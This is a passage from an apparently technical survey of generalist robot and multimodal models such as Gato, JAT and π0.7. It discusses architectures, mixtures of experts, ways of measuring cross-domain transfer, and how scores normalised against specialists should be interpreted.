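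π0.7 uses both FAST tokens and flow matching. Its backbone is Gemma 3, a pretrained image-and-text model with 4 billion parameters, and its action expert has 860 million. The backbone learns to predict FAST tokens with the usual next-token loss. The action expert can read all the backbone's internal activations and learns by flow matching, but its training signal stops at the boundary and never changes the backbone. Ai and colleagues give the stability of the next-token loss as the reason. Robot data therefore shape the backbone only through the FAST tokens, while the action expert produces the commands that the robot carries out.

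Several details of π0.7 address problems that Gato had with its context and data. The image encoder compresses up to six earlier frames, one second apart, into the same number of tokens as a single frame. Like JAT, π0.7 takes in the robot's joint readings as one vector per timestep, whereas the previous model, π0.6, wrote them out as text tokens.

Ai and colleagues also keep failed and clumsy episodes, the kind that DeepMind filtered out of Gato's data. They label each episode with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes, and put these labels in the prompt. At run time they always prompt for quality 5 and no mistakes, much as Decision Transformer was given the desired return. A version of their model without the labels did worse on every task tested in the comparison.

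A prompt for π0.7 can also contain a subgoal image, a picture of the scene as it should look a few seconds later. A separate model with 14 billion parameters generates these images. They make training much faster because the network only has to predict which action leads from one picture to the next. Only a quarter of the training examples include them, to keep π0.7 from depending on them.

ScaleVLA separates the backbone from the action head further by updating only the action head during robot training. Its title gives a total of 552 billion parameters. The developers compute the backbone's features once and store them for reuse throughout training, and the deployed model runs the backbone only once for each chunk of actions. This makes a very large backbone practical. Robot training can't damage the backbone's language ability, but the backbone also learns nothing from the robot data.

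Other robot models show how easily designers can replace the action part. *VLAFlow* (2026) connects the action expert to the backbone by letting it read the keys and values the backbone has already computed. *MambaAct* (2026) keeps the backbone of π0.5, trains it further, and replaces its 311.5-million-parameter action expert with a different type of network a tenth of the size.

Google DeepMind has followed a similar path with its Gemini models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes an action model that the company built by giving Gemini 2.0 robot-specific training. The model page for *Gemini Robotics 1.5* lists text and images as inputs and text and actions as outputs. The newest version divides the work between models. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, presents an action model that can control an entire humanoid, a reasoning model that plans and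 talks to people, and a smaller action model that runs on the robot itself. According to Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the reasoning model can hand over movement to any action model. PaLM-E divides the work in a similar way. *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) states that the smaller action model builds on Gemma rather than on the full Gemini.

### Separate parameters and mixtures of experts

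A larger network has more room for many domains, but every token then costs more computation, which Gato could not afford on the robot. A mixture of experts loosens the connection between size and cost. In each layer, a small router network scores many parallel blocks of parameters, the experts, and only the k blocks with the highest scores process the token x:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \mathrm{top}\,k} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

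E_i is the output of expert i and g_i is the weight that the router gives it. A small test model from Baidu uses 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so only 454 million of its 3.2 billion parameters are active at a time. The computer still has to store all 3.2 billion, which is a problem for a model that runs on a robot.

Kaiser and colleagues' MultiModel contained mixture-of-experts layers in 2017. The newer question is whether the designers or the router should decide which experts serve which modality. In a mixture of transformers, the designers decide. *Representation Forcing for Bottleneck-Free Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) uses this layout, following the earlier model BAGEL. All tokens go through the same attention layers, but the blocks between those layers exist in three versions: one for understanding text and images, one for predicting a coarse image representation, and one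 for generating pixels. Each token's type determines which version it uses. The modalities can therefore exchange information through attention while much of the processing stays separate.

The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with around a trillion parameters, which Baidu trained from scratch on text, images, video and audio. The model activates less than 3% of its network for each token. A router selects experts for the token from one common pool, using only the token's vector, without a label for its modality.

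Baidu then examined which experts the router had chosen and found that some are active for every modality, but many are used mainly for one. This partly supports Sourbut's guess that a generalist network handles its domains mostly separately. The choice of experts also depends on the task. The model uses similar experts to read images and video, but the experts it uses to read images overlap relatively little with those it uses to generate them. Text shares more experts with images and video in the deeper layers than in the early ones.

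Baidu measured the overlap by taking the most used quarter of experts for each modality and dividing the number that two modalities have in common by the number that appear in either set. Two quarters chosen at random would score about 0.14, so low values mean little. Even a high overlap shows only that two modalities use the same weights, not whether sharing them helps or harms either one. Testing whether separate parameters reduce interference requires training models with and without them.

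Designers can also use a mixture of experts only in the action part of the model. *PAMAE* (2026) replaces π0's single action expert with several that specialise in different phases of a movement, which increases the size of the action part from 300 to 450 million parameters.

### How much is still one token sequence

The table compares Gato with four later systems.

| System | What the modalities share | What is separate |
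|---|---|---|
| Gato (2022) | Transformer and next-token loss | Image patch encoder |
| Emu3.5 (2025) | Transformer and next-token loss | Image tokeniser, optional diffusion decoders |
| ERNIE 5.0 (2026) | Attention layers, router and pool of experts | Tokenisers, visual encoders for reading, diffusion refiner |
| π0.7 (2026) | Backbone for images, text and robot state | Action expert, model for subgoal images |
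| ScaleVLA (2026) | Backbone that robot training leaves unchanged | Action head |

Emu3.5 stays closest to Gato's format, but it predicts images as well as reading them. The survey *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (2026) distinguishes pure token models like this from systems in which a language model guides a separate decoder. The boundary is not sharp, since Emu3.5 can also pass its tokens to a diffusion decoder.

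ERNIE 5.0 keeps one sequence but does not always predict one token at a time. It generates text token by token, but it generates an image in stages of increasing resolution, predicting all the tokens of a stage together. Baidu found that the compressed tokens used to generate images lose information the model needs to understand images, so input images go through different encoders. A diffusion model adds detail to the images that ERNIE generates. Baidu trained this model separately to avoid a conflict between the token-prediction and diffusion losses, although Transfusion trains one network on both.

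Robot models have moved further from Gato's design. Images, instructions and sensor readings still enter π0.7's backbone as one sequence, but the actions come from a different set of weights trained with a different loss. π0.7 therefore only partly meets the strict definition of a generalist sequence model. Gemini Robotics 2 is a family of models, so success at a long task may depend on both the planner and the action model.

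The separations also limit the directions of transfer. In Gato, training on any domain can change almost every weight, whereas in ScaleVLA knowledge from the web can help the robot but not the other way round.

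## How cross-domain transfer is measured

To measure transfer, researchers compare two models on the same target task, one that trained on other domains and one that did not. They also have to decide what else to hold equal, such as model size or training compute. Depending on that choice, the same training runs can count as evidence for transfer or for interference.

### The basic difference

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, put the comparison into a formula. Let A be a training procedure, T the data for the target task, S the data from other domains, and R the expected loss on new examples of the target task. With the sign chosen so that positive numbers mean help, the transfer from S to T is

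$$\Delta = R(A(\varnothing, T)) - R(A(S, T))$$

A positive Δ indicates positive transfer, and a negative Δ indicates interference. Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and call the result the negative transfer gap.

Both sides of the comparison use the same procedure A, so that only the data differ. Kaiser and colleagues did not meet this condition with the MultiModel, because the joint version was also larger than the single-task ones.

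Δ depends on the amount of target data as well as on the two domains. Wang and colleagues point out that with no labelled target examples, the model without source data is close to random, so almost any source will look helpful. With plenty of target examples, even a slightly different source can lower performance. The amount of source data can matter too. In *UniWAM*'s (2026) robot experiments, adding first-person human video lowered performance when the datasets were small, and the developers suggest that transfer may need larger datasets.

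### One joint model, four comparisons

Suppose a joint model with N parameters trains on 10 billion tokens from the target domain and 10 billion from another domain, and reaches a loss of 2.35 on the target. A specialist of the same size reaches 2.40 with 10 billion target tokens and 2.30 with 20 billion. Suppose also that halving a specialist's size raises its loss by 0.06.

Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the joint model takes as much compute to train as the specialist trained on 20B tokens, and twice as much as the specialist trained on 10B.

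| What is equal | Alternative to the joint model | Target loss of the alternative | Advantage of the joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and target data | One specialist of size N, 10B target tokens | 2.40 | +0.05 |
| Model size and training compute | One specialist of size N, 20B target tokens | 2.30 | −0.05 |
| Total parameters and target data | Two specialists of size N/2, 10B tokens each | 2.46 | +0.11 |
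| Total parameters and total compute | Two specialists of size N/2, 20B tokens each | 2.36 | +0.01 |

The joint model shows positive transfer at equal target data and a loss at equal compute, and both results are correct. The equal-data comparison is relevant to a hospital that is limited to 10B tokens of its own records, because it shows whether outside data add anything. If a company can collect as much target data as it likes but has a fixed training budget, the equal-compute comparison matters more. It shows a loss because tokens from the other domain replaced target tokens that would have helped more.

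Comparing models at equal total parameters makes sense when memory is limited, as on a robot that has to perform both tasks and can hold either one network of size N or two of size N/2. In the example, the joint model clearly outperforms the specialists when each specialist has 10B tokens, but it also used twice as much compute as the two specialists together. When compute is equalised as well, its advantage shrinks to 0.01. The joint model also takes more compute to run, since each token passes through N parameters instead of N/2. In a mixture of experts, "equal parameters" can mean equal stored parameters or equal active parameters, and these counts can differ by a factor of thirty or more.

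The equal-compute row counts all the compute spent on the other domain against the target task, which is unfair if both tasks are needed. Two specialists of size N, each trained on 10B tokens from its own domain, would use the same total compute as the joint model, and the joint model would beat the target specialist by 0.05. Whether the joint model is the better choice then depends on its loss on the other domain, which the comparisons above don't include, because a joint model can gain on one domain and lose more on the other.

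A difference of 0.05 also has to be larger than the variation between repeated runs. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) trained their smallest and largest models with three random seeds each and found that validation loss varied by less than 0.3%. By that standard, the hypothetical gap of 0.05, about 2% of the loss, would be real, but the advantage of 0.01 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

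### Following the learning curve

The comparisons so far use one number from the end of training, but transfer can also change how a model learns. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes five measures based on learning curves. In the table, P(t) is performance on the target after an amount t of training on the target. The subscript 1 marks a learner with earlier training on other tasks, and 0 marks one without it.

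| Measure | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initial advantage, or "jumpstart" | P₁(0) − P₀(0) | Ignores all learning on the target |
| Final level | P₁(end) − P₀(end) | It is often unclear when learning has finished |
| Time to a threshold c | t₀(c) − t₁(c) | Depends on the choice of c |
| Total reward | Area under P₁ − area under P₀ | Depends on how long training lasts |
| Transfer ratio | (Area under P₁ − area under P₀) / area under P₀ | Depends on where the reward scale has its zero |

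These measures can give different results for the same pair of learning curves. Suppose a pretrained robot stacks blocks successfully 30% of the time before it has seen a demonstration, reaches 60% after 20 demonstrations, and levels off at 80%. A robot without pretraining starts at 0%, reaches 60% after 50 demonstrations, and also levels off at 80%. The pretrained robot started 30 percentage points higher and needed 30 fewer demonstrations to reach 60%, but someone who reports only the final level will conclude that nothing transferred.

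Taylor and Stone show that the transfer ratio can't be used to compare tasks, even though it has no units, because it depends on how rewards are assigned. If the areas under the learning curves are 1,000 with transfer and 500 without, the ratio is 1.0. If both learners receive one extra point per episode for 500 episodes, the areas become 1,500 and 1,000, and the ratio falls to 0.5, although neither learner behaves differently. Taylor and Stone conclude that none of the five measures is suitable for comparing transfer in one domain with transfer in another.

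Measured transfer also depends on whether the time spent on earlier training is counted. If a developer trains on other tasks only in order to learn the target, that time belongs in the total. If the earlier training has already happened for other reasons, only training on the target counts. Most of the methods in Taylor and Stone's survey did not count the time spent on the earlier tasks. The same choice arises with large pretrained models. Someone who downloads one can reasonably leave pretraining out of the total, but a laboratory deciding whether to pretrain one cannot.

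### How much target data pretraining replaces

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer in units of data. They pretrained transformers on English text, fine-tuned them on Python code, and worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed without the pretraining. They call this amount the effective data transferred, D_T. If D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and N the number of parameters, D_T is the number that satisfies

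$$L_{\mathrm{scratch}}(N,\, D_F + D_T) = L_{\mathrm{pretrained}}(N,\, D_F)$$

To find D_T, the researchers trained models from scratch on different amounts of Python and looked for the amount at which the loss matched that of the fine-tuned model. For a model with 40 million parameters, fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python (D_F), D_T was about a thousand times D_F, or around 300 million characters. The text corpus contained 24 billion characters, about 80 for every character of Python it replaced. Pre-training on text is therefore an inefficient substitute if Python is as easy to collect as English, but very useful when no more Python is available.

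The measure shows why the sign of transfer changed for the invented joint model. The specialist's loss falls by 0.10 when its data double from 10B to 20B tokens. If loss falls linearly with the logarithm of the token count, the specialist would need 10B × √2, or about 14.1B, target tokens to match the joint model's loss of 2.35. The 10B tokens from the other domain therefore replaced about 4.1B target tokens, so each was worth about 0.41 of a target token. With any value between 0 and 1, the joint model does better than the specialist at equal target data and worse at equal compute.

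The equal-compute specialist needs 20B different target tokens, which may not exist. It could instead make two passes through 10B tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a second pass through image data is worth about 63% of a pass through fresh data. Two passes would then be worth 16.3B fresh tokens, and the hypothetical specialist would reach about 2.33. It would still beat the joint model, but by 0.02 instead of 0.05. Anyone who reports an equal-compute result should therefore say whether the specialist's data were fresh or repeated.

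Estimates of effective data become unreliable once target data are plentiful, because the from-scratch curve is then nearly flat and a tiny change in loss corresponds to a huge change in data. Target data hidden in the pretraining set can also be counted as transfer, since web text contains some Python. To check for this, Hernandez and colleagues started from the performance of their larger models before fine-tuning, which was about what they would expect from training on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. They then added that much Python to the pretraining data. If the text had already contained 0.3% Python and nothing else had helped, the effective data should have doubled. It rose 4.5-fold, so most of the original effect must have come from the rest of the text.

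When small models were trained on very large amounts of Python, the pretrained ones did worse than those trained from scratch. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, the idea being that pretraining can leave the weights in a state that is hard to adapt. They did not test whether better training settings would remove the effect. A related measure, the "transfer gap", concerns the most that pretraining could contribute. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines it using the limit that a fitted scaling law approaches as pretraining data become infinite.

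Robotics researchers can count demonstrations in the same way. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a robot model that learns first from first-person video of people, then from demonstrations by a simulated robot. When backgrounds and table textures were changed, the model did better with 5,000 hours of human video and five demonstrations per task than with fifty demonstrations per task and no human video. But in the original scenes, it succeeded 50.1% of the time with human video and ten demonstrations per task, compared with 69.5% with fifty demonstrations and no human video. The number of demonstrations saved therefore depends on the test conditions as well as on the two datasets.

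### Many domains at once

With several domains, researchers can arrange the results in a transfer matrix. They train one model on each domain i and test every model on every domain j. If S_j is the score on domain j, M_i the model after training on domain i, and M_0 the model before that training, each cell contains

$$\Delta_{ij} = S_j(M_i) - S_j(M_0)$$

In *Gym-V*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) built such a matrix for an image-and-text model and six categories of visual puzzles. They held out two environments in each category for testing, so the diagonal measures generalisation within a category. The other cells measure transfer between categories. The matrix need not be symmetric, because training on logic puzzles can help with perception puzzles more than the reverse.

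Meng and colleagues summarise each row by its "transfer breadth":

$$B(i) = \sum_j \max(0, \Delta_{ij})$$

This sum leaves out all harm and, as calculated, includes the diagonal, which is not transfer between domains. Without the diagonal, the top-ranked category falls to fifth of six. Adding up a row also counts a point in one domain as equal to a point in another, and normalising the scores only partly justifies this.

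This kind of matrix tests models that had no training on the target domain beyond what M_0 had. A generalist such as Gato trains on the target and the other domains together, so a better test for it is to train one model on domains i and j jointly and subtract a specialist's score on j from that model's score on j. This test may show a gain even where the first matrix shows none, since what a model learns from i may become useful only once it has some data from j. Joint training requires more models. For six domains, it takes 15 models for the pairs and six specialists, compared with six models for the simpler matrix. It also doesn't measure effects that appear only when three or more domains are combined.

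An interaction term in a scaling law summarises many joint runs in a few numbers. An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and its amount of training data. Khandelwal and colleagues add a correction that raises or lowers the effective number of target tokens depending on how much data from each other modality is in the mix. Each direction has its own coefficient, so text can affect images differently from how images affect text. A second correction adjusts the effective number of parameters to represent modalities competing for the network's capacity. Fitting these corrections required runs on each modality alone as well as on mixtures.

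Once fitted, the formula predicts the loss for any size and mixture in its range, which allows comparisons at equal data, equal compute or equal parameters without new runs. But the coefficients depend on the formula's form. Khandelwal and colleagues also tried a separate competition coefficient for each pair of modalities, but dropped it because it overfitted their data. They expect the fitted values to change with the tokenisers and the training loss.

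### Choosing a baseline for a pretrained model

Researchers often compare a pretrained model with one that starts from random weights. This shows whether pretraining helped, but not which part of it did. Almost any sensible pretraining can give a network useful basic features and a better starting point for fine-tuning, and when target data are scarce, a randomly initialised model may barely learn the task. If a generalist outperforms the randomly initialised model on a new Atari game, its advantage may come entirely from pretraining on other Atari games.

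DeepMind tested Gato on held-out tasks from four starting points: pretraining on all the data, pretraining only on data from the target task's domain, pretraining on text and images without control data, and no pretraining. The difference in results between pretraining on all the data and no pretraining is the total benefit of pretraining. The difference between all-data and same-domain pretraining shows what the other domains contributed. The difference between text-and-image pretraining and no pretraining shows whether text and images alone help with control.

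Comparing Gato with a model pretrained only on the same domain requires choosing whether to match training steps or passes through that domain's data. Meta-World made up only about 9% of Gato's training samples, so a model trained on Meta-World alone for the same number of steps would make about 11 times as many passes through those data. Training it for the same number of passes instead would use a small fraction of the compute.

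*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) used a similar set of baselines to test whether human video helps a robot with dexterous hands. Pretraining on 20,854 hours of video improved average task completion by more than 55% over training from scratch. A stronger baseline was pretrained on only about 54 hours of human and robot data, recorded with matching cameras and similar tasks. The model pretrained on the large video dataset still did better on most tasks, and a model that used both datasets did best overall. The smaller dataset's baseline shows how much of the gain over training from scratch a few dozen hours of better-chosen data can provide.

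The label "no pretraining" can also mislead. The model in *Open-HumanWAM* builds on Wan2.2, a pretrained video generator, so even its baseline without human video has already learned from other video. The comparison measures what human video adds to that baseline.

### When loss and behaviour disagree

Most of these measures use either loss or task success, and the two may disagree. According to Gato's model card, a summary of the model's uses and tests, DeepMind chose not to report validation loss because it did not correlate well with return on the held-out tasks. A model can therefore show positive transfer in loss without succeeding more often at the task.

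An average over recorded actions can hide large differences in success rate, partly because small errors accumulate. In a hypothetical 400-step robot task where any serious mistake ruins the attempt, a policy with a 0.1% chance of such a mistake per step succeeds about 67% of the time, while one with a 0.5% chance succeeds about 13% of the time. The two policies would look almost the same in the average. The average also gives every step equal weight, although closing the gripper at the right moment may matter more than a hundred steps of moving through empty space.

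Recordings can also leave out the situation in which a model fails. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the errors of four types of robot policy on recorded demonstrations with the results of 930 trials on a real arm. The policy with the lowest error in its predicted actions succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its starting position. The recordings could not reveal this failure because in every demonstration the human operator moved the arm. Many demonstrations also began with a pause, during which predicting no movement counted as correct. When Cowling removed the pauses from the training data, success in matched runs rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. The validation numbers had not predicted this improvement.

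Part of the mismatch comes from scoring the policies over different numbers of future steps. But two of them, SmolVLA and π0.5, were scored over the same number, and with 200 demonstrations their prediction errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, while SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. When Cowling counted only trials in which the arm moved, the rates were 71% and 73%. Prediction error therefore indicated how well a policy performed the task once it had started, but not whether it would start. The study tested one task on one arm, in dimmer light than in the demonstrations, so the mismatch may be larger or smaller on other robots.

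For models trained with diffusion or flow matching, the loss can rise while the actions improve. As Cowling's models of this kind trained for longer, their loss on unseen demonstrations rose two- to five-fold, while the error in their actions stayed level or fell, by up to 29%. The loss measures how well the network repairs noisy actions at every noise level, but the robot carries out only the final result. Researchers who compare such models by this loss could therefore report interference where the actions had improved.

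Other studies find close agreement between loss and success. Zheng and colleagues pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video and report that validation loss correlated strongly with performance on the real robot. *UniWAM* reports a similar trend. But the amount of data varied in both studies, and more data tends to improve both loss and behaviour. Cowling also found that lower error accompanied more success as the number of demonstrations increased, but the correlation was no stronger than the number of demonstrations alone would produce. The correlation disappeared among models trained on the same demonstrations.

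A fair comparison of transfer often keeps the amount of data fixed and changes only its source. *HumanScale* (2026) compares pretraining on human video with pretraining on robot data by the lowest validation loss each reaches. The finding that validation loss tracks task success as datasets grow does not establish that, of two equally large datasets, the one with lower loss also leads to higher success. *Open-HumanWAM* therefore repeats the comparison using equal hours of each kind of data and measuring task success in simulation.

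Success rates directly measure how well a model performs a task, but they are noisy. Ten trials leave a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Distinguishing a success rate of 50% from one of 55% by two standard errors takes about 800 trials of each model. At half a minute per trial, that is nearly seven hours of robot time per model, not counting the time to put the objects back.

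## Scores against specialists, and what they establish

To test a generalist for parity, researchers usually express its score on each task as a percentage of a specialist's score. Raw scores have no common scale: a very good result is 21 points in Pong and several hundred thousand in Atlantis. If s is the model's average score on a task, the usual formula is

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{random}}} \times 100\%$$

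On a normalised scale, a random policy scores 0% and the reference scores 100%. The score is expert-normalised if the reference is the agent that supplied the training data, and human-normalised if it is a person. In Pong, for example, JAT averages 13.7 points, its expert 21.0 and a random policy −20.7. JAT's expert-normalised score is therefore (13.7 + 20.7) / (21.0 + 20.7), or 82%.

### The published scores

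DeepMind ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and reports that it scored above 50% of the expert score on more than 450 of 604 tasks. Gato matched or beat the average human on 23 of 51 Atari games and more than doubled the human score on 11. The single-game agents that produced its training data still outperformed it. The table gives Gato's average expert-normalised score in each domain.

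| Domain | Tasks | Gato's average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (instructions in a grid world) | 46 | 93.2% |
| DM Lab (first-person 3D worlds) | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0% |
| DM Manipulation Playground (simulated robot arm) | 4 | 83.8% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 1 | 68.0% |
| DM Control Suite, from sensor readings | 30 | 63.6% |
| Modular RL (walking bodies with missing limbs) | 38 | 62.9% |
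| Procgen (randomly generated arcade games) | 16 | 60.8% |
| Block stacking in simulation | 1 | 58.0% |
| Atari, additional games | 28 | 57.8% |
| Atari, main set | 51 | 30.9% |
| DM Control Suite, from images | 28 | 26.3% |

DeepMind compared Gato on the real robot with a policy that Lee, Devin and colleagues had trained only to stack blocks, using behaviour cloning. Both had to stack five sets of shapes that were not in their training data. DeepMind calls the results comparable on every set. Gato's success rate was 24.5% on the first set, against 23% for the single-task policy, 50.5% against 39.3% on the third, and 66.5% against 66% on the fifth.

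DeepMind also trained two specialist models, each on a single domain. An Atari-only model with Gato's architecture and size reached human level on 44 of the 51 games. A Meta-World-only model with 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, had an average success rate of 96.6% across 50 tasks.

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network with 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games. All its data came from one domain, so it is a generalist only across games. Its interquartile mean score, the average over the middle half of the games, was 126% of human performance. On 28 of the 41 games, it outscored a network that learned all the games online, by playing them. That network's median score was 68% of human performance.

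Specialists trained on one game each still did best, and the Multi-Game Decision Transformer came closest to them. In a chart caption in Google's announcement, *Training Generalist Agents with Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Xu and Lee (2022) describe the model more generously, as "even comparable to specialist agents".

JAT is less than a sixth of Gato's size. Gallouédec and colleagues report that it scored 65.8% of expert performance overall, measured as an interquartile mean. JAT beat the average human on 21 of 57 Atari games.

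All three systems can clearly perform many kinds of tasks, but whether any of them matches specialists depends on how the researchers counted tasks, chose the reference agents and averaged the results.

### What counts as a task

The figure of 604 tasks appears to combine 596 control tasks with eight vision and language datasets. The datasets have no expert score, and one of the control tasks uses a real robot, so at most 595 tasks could have passed the 50% threshold in simulation. Using 595 as the total instead of 604 raises Gato's share of tasks passed from about 75% to 76%.

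For text and images, DeepMind shows samples instead of scores, and that gap matters more than the percentage. The captions are a fair sample because DeepMind took the first several held-out images and the first three captions for each. The dialogues are hand-picked, and DeepMind acknowledges that Gato's replies are often superficial or factually wrong. The samples show that Gato can produce captions and conversation, but not that it matches a captioning model or a chatbot.

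The count also gives most weight to the domains with the most tasks. DM Lab provides 254 of the 596 control tasks. More than 230 of these are handcrafted levels that keep almost the same map between episodes and vary mainly in details such as wall colour and lighting. A model that clones an expert can do well on such a level by memorising a route.

The table above covers 542 tasks. Gato's average is about 76% if every task counts equally, about 65% if every domain counts equally, and 62% if DM Lab is excluded and the remaining tasks count equally. All three averages are valid, but someone who mainly cares about robot arms or arcade games learns little from them.

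### What half of an expert's score means

A score of 50% falls short of parity with the specialist, and Gato reached higher thresholds on fewer tasks. In Meta-World, it scored above 50% on 44 of 45 tasks, above 80% on 35 and above 90% on only three. On the DM Control Suite tasks with sensor readings, it scored above 50% on 21 of 30 tasks and above 80% on 18.

The percentage can also mean different things on different tasks. Many simulated robot tasks give points for partial progress, so a policy can earn a fair share of the expert's score without ever finishing. In Meta-World's bin-picking task, JAT averaged 47% of the expert's score, but individual episodes varied so much that it probably succeeded in some and achieved almost nothing in others. In a task that involves sliding a plate back, it averaged 24% with hardly any variation, which suggests that it repeated the same incomplete movement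 every time. A success rate would distinguish occasional success from consistent partial progress.

Normalised scores can't be compared directly with success rates. Gato's 87.0% on Meta-World is a percentage of the expert's score, while the 96.6% for the small model trained only on Meta-World is the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The difference of almost ten points therefore doesn't measure how much better the specialist is.

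### How good the experts are

A high expert-normalised score is easier to reach when the expert is weak. In the Atari game Asterix, JAT scored 800 points and its expert scored 3,699.6, which gives JAT a normalised score of 17%. Gallouédec and colleagues point out that R2D2, a strong Atari-playing agent, scores 999,153. With R2D2 as the reference, JAT's normalised score would be about 0.06%.

Kangaroo is a similar case. JAT scored 378 points against its expert's 574, for a normalised score of 62%. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer averaged 12,700 points in the same game. If that average counted as 100%, JAT would score less than 3%. The two teams used different game settings, but this probably doesn't explain a twentyfold gap.

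Some experts hardly learned their game. In Pitfall, JAT reached 98% of the expert's performance, but that expert finished with slightly less than zero points. In Bowling, the expert did worse than random play, so a normalised score would be meaningless, and Gallouédec and colleagues don't report one.

A strong expert lowers a model's relative score. JAT's Breakout expert averaged 703 points, so JAT's 8.8 points count as 1% of expert performance. Across all Atari games, JAT's interquartile mean is 14.1% of expert performance but 37.6% of human performance. Human level is often the easier standard in Atari, so a model can reach it on many games and still be far behind the best specialists.

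In DM Lab, Gato's largest domain, the expert was a single agent that DeepMind trained jointly on 18 levels. DeepMind recorded it playing those levels and the 237 handcrafted ones, which it had not trained on, so it was not a specialist in most of the tasks. Gato's 91.4% therefore mostly measures how well it copies a multi-task agent on levels that were new to that agent. Separate agents trained on each level might have set a much higher standard.

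### Averages that disagree

Researchers then have to combine the normalised scores. Suppose a model scores 0, 2, 5, 10, 15, 30, 90 and 100% on eight games. The plain average is 31.5%. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the rest, which gives 15%. The median, the midpoint between the fourth and fifth scores, is 12.5%.

JAT's results show the same effect. Gallouédec and colleagues report interquartile means as their main results but use plain averages when they compare JAT with Gato.

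| Domain | JAT, interquartile mean | JAT, plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | 14.1% | 31.1% |
| BabyAI | 99.0% | 86.2% |
| Meta-World | 65.5% | 62.8% |
| MuJoCo (simulated bodies) | 84.8% | 73.6% |

In Atari, the plain average is higher because JAT comes close to its expert on a few games, such as Krull and Boxing, and scores almost nothing on many others. In BabyAI, the average is lower because JAT masters most levels but does badly on a few, scoring 2% on the worst.

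The choice of average explains only part of the Atari gap. The rounded scores that Gallouédec and colleagues list for individual games have an interquartile mean of about 15%, close to the reported figure, but a plain average of only about 25%. For the comparison with Gato, they estimated the scores of random agents, which may account for some of the remaining difference. JAT's lead of 0.2 points over Gato (31.1% to 30.9%) is meaningless, because the two models' scores are relative to different experts. Gallouédec and colleagues write that JAT outperforms Gato, but they also advise great caution for this reason.

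The interquartile mean is well justified, because one extreme result could dominate a plain average of human-normalised scores. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, for example, scored 3.1 million points in Atlantis, where random play earns about 13,000. Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). According to Lee, Nachum and colleagues, Agarwal's group objected to the median because it varies a lot and may not change even if a model scores zero on nearly half the tasks.

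The interquartile mean still ignores the worst quarter of the tasks, which is a serious drawback in a test of parity. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer's interquartile mean was 126%, even though it fell below random play in Bank Heist, Gravitar, Time Pilot and Wizard of Wor, judging by the random scores that Gallouédec and colleagues list. A robust average can show that a model usually does well, but whether one model can replace 41 specialists also depends on its failures.

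### Why the Atari-only model did better

The Atari-only model, which had the same architecture and number of parameters as Gato, reached human level on 21 more games than Gato did. It fell short on only seven games, and the experts in the training data were also below human level on those, so it could hardly have done better by this measure.

DeepMind suggests that Gato lacks capacity and might catch up if it were larger. Its 1.18 billion parameters have to handle almost 600 control tasks as well as text and images, while the Atari-only model uses the same number for 51 games. DeepMind's comparison of model sizes offers some support for this explanation. After the same number of training tokens, Gato outperformed versions with 364 million and 79 million parameters, averaged over all domains.

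The Atari-only model may also have trained longer on Atari data than Gato did. The main Atari dataset supplied 9.5% of Gato's training samples, so Gato made an estimated 40 passes through it. An Atari-only model trained for the same million steps would have made about 416 passes. DeepMind does not report how long the Atari-only model trained, so the real difference could be larger or smaller.

Forty passes make it unlikely that Gato saw too few examples. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a second pass through image data is worth 63% of a fresh one. If each further pass were worth 63% of the pass before it, 40 passes and 416 passes would each be worth about 2.7 fresh ones. This is only a rough guide, because it extends an estimate for the second pass to hundreds of passes, and from loss on images to scores in games.

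Gato's results in other domains also suggest that a lack of data doesn't explain its weaker Atari scores. It processed about a billion tokens per Atari game, about as many as per Meta-World task or BabyAI level, but it came much closer to its experts in those two domains. It also trained on 28 Atari games outside the specialist's 51, so its Atari data didn't lack variety either.

But a network may need many updates to reproduce precise actions, even from examples it has seen dozens of times. Atari's share of the training signal was probably below 9.5%, because Gato's loss skips observation tokens. The estimate is therefore evidence against a shortage of data, but Gato may still have trained too little on the data it had.

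DeepMind could separate these explanations by evaluating the Atari-only model after about 95,000 steps, when it would have processed as many tokens from the main Atari set as Gato did. If it had reached human level on about 44 games by then, the amount of Atari training would not explain the gap, and sharing the network with other domains would be the likely cause. If it had reached human level on only about 23, the gap would come mostly from Gato's smaller amount of Atari training. Training a larger Gato on the same mixture could then show how much of any remaining gap is due to capacity.

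### The ceiling on imitation

Gato and JAT learn control by behaviour cloning, so their experts' scores are a rough ceiling on their own. JAT did score 105% of its expert on one BabyAI level, perhaps because it didn't reproduce the expert's occasional failures. If researchers later train a better specialist, a cloned generalist falls further behind until they retrain it on new data.

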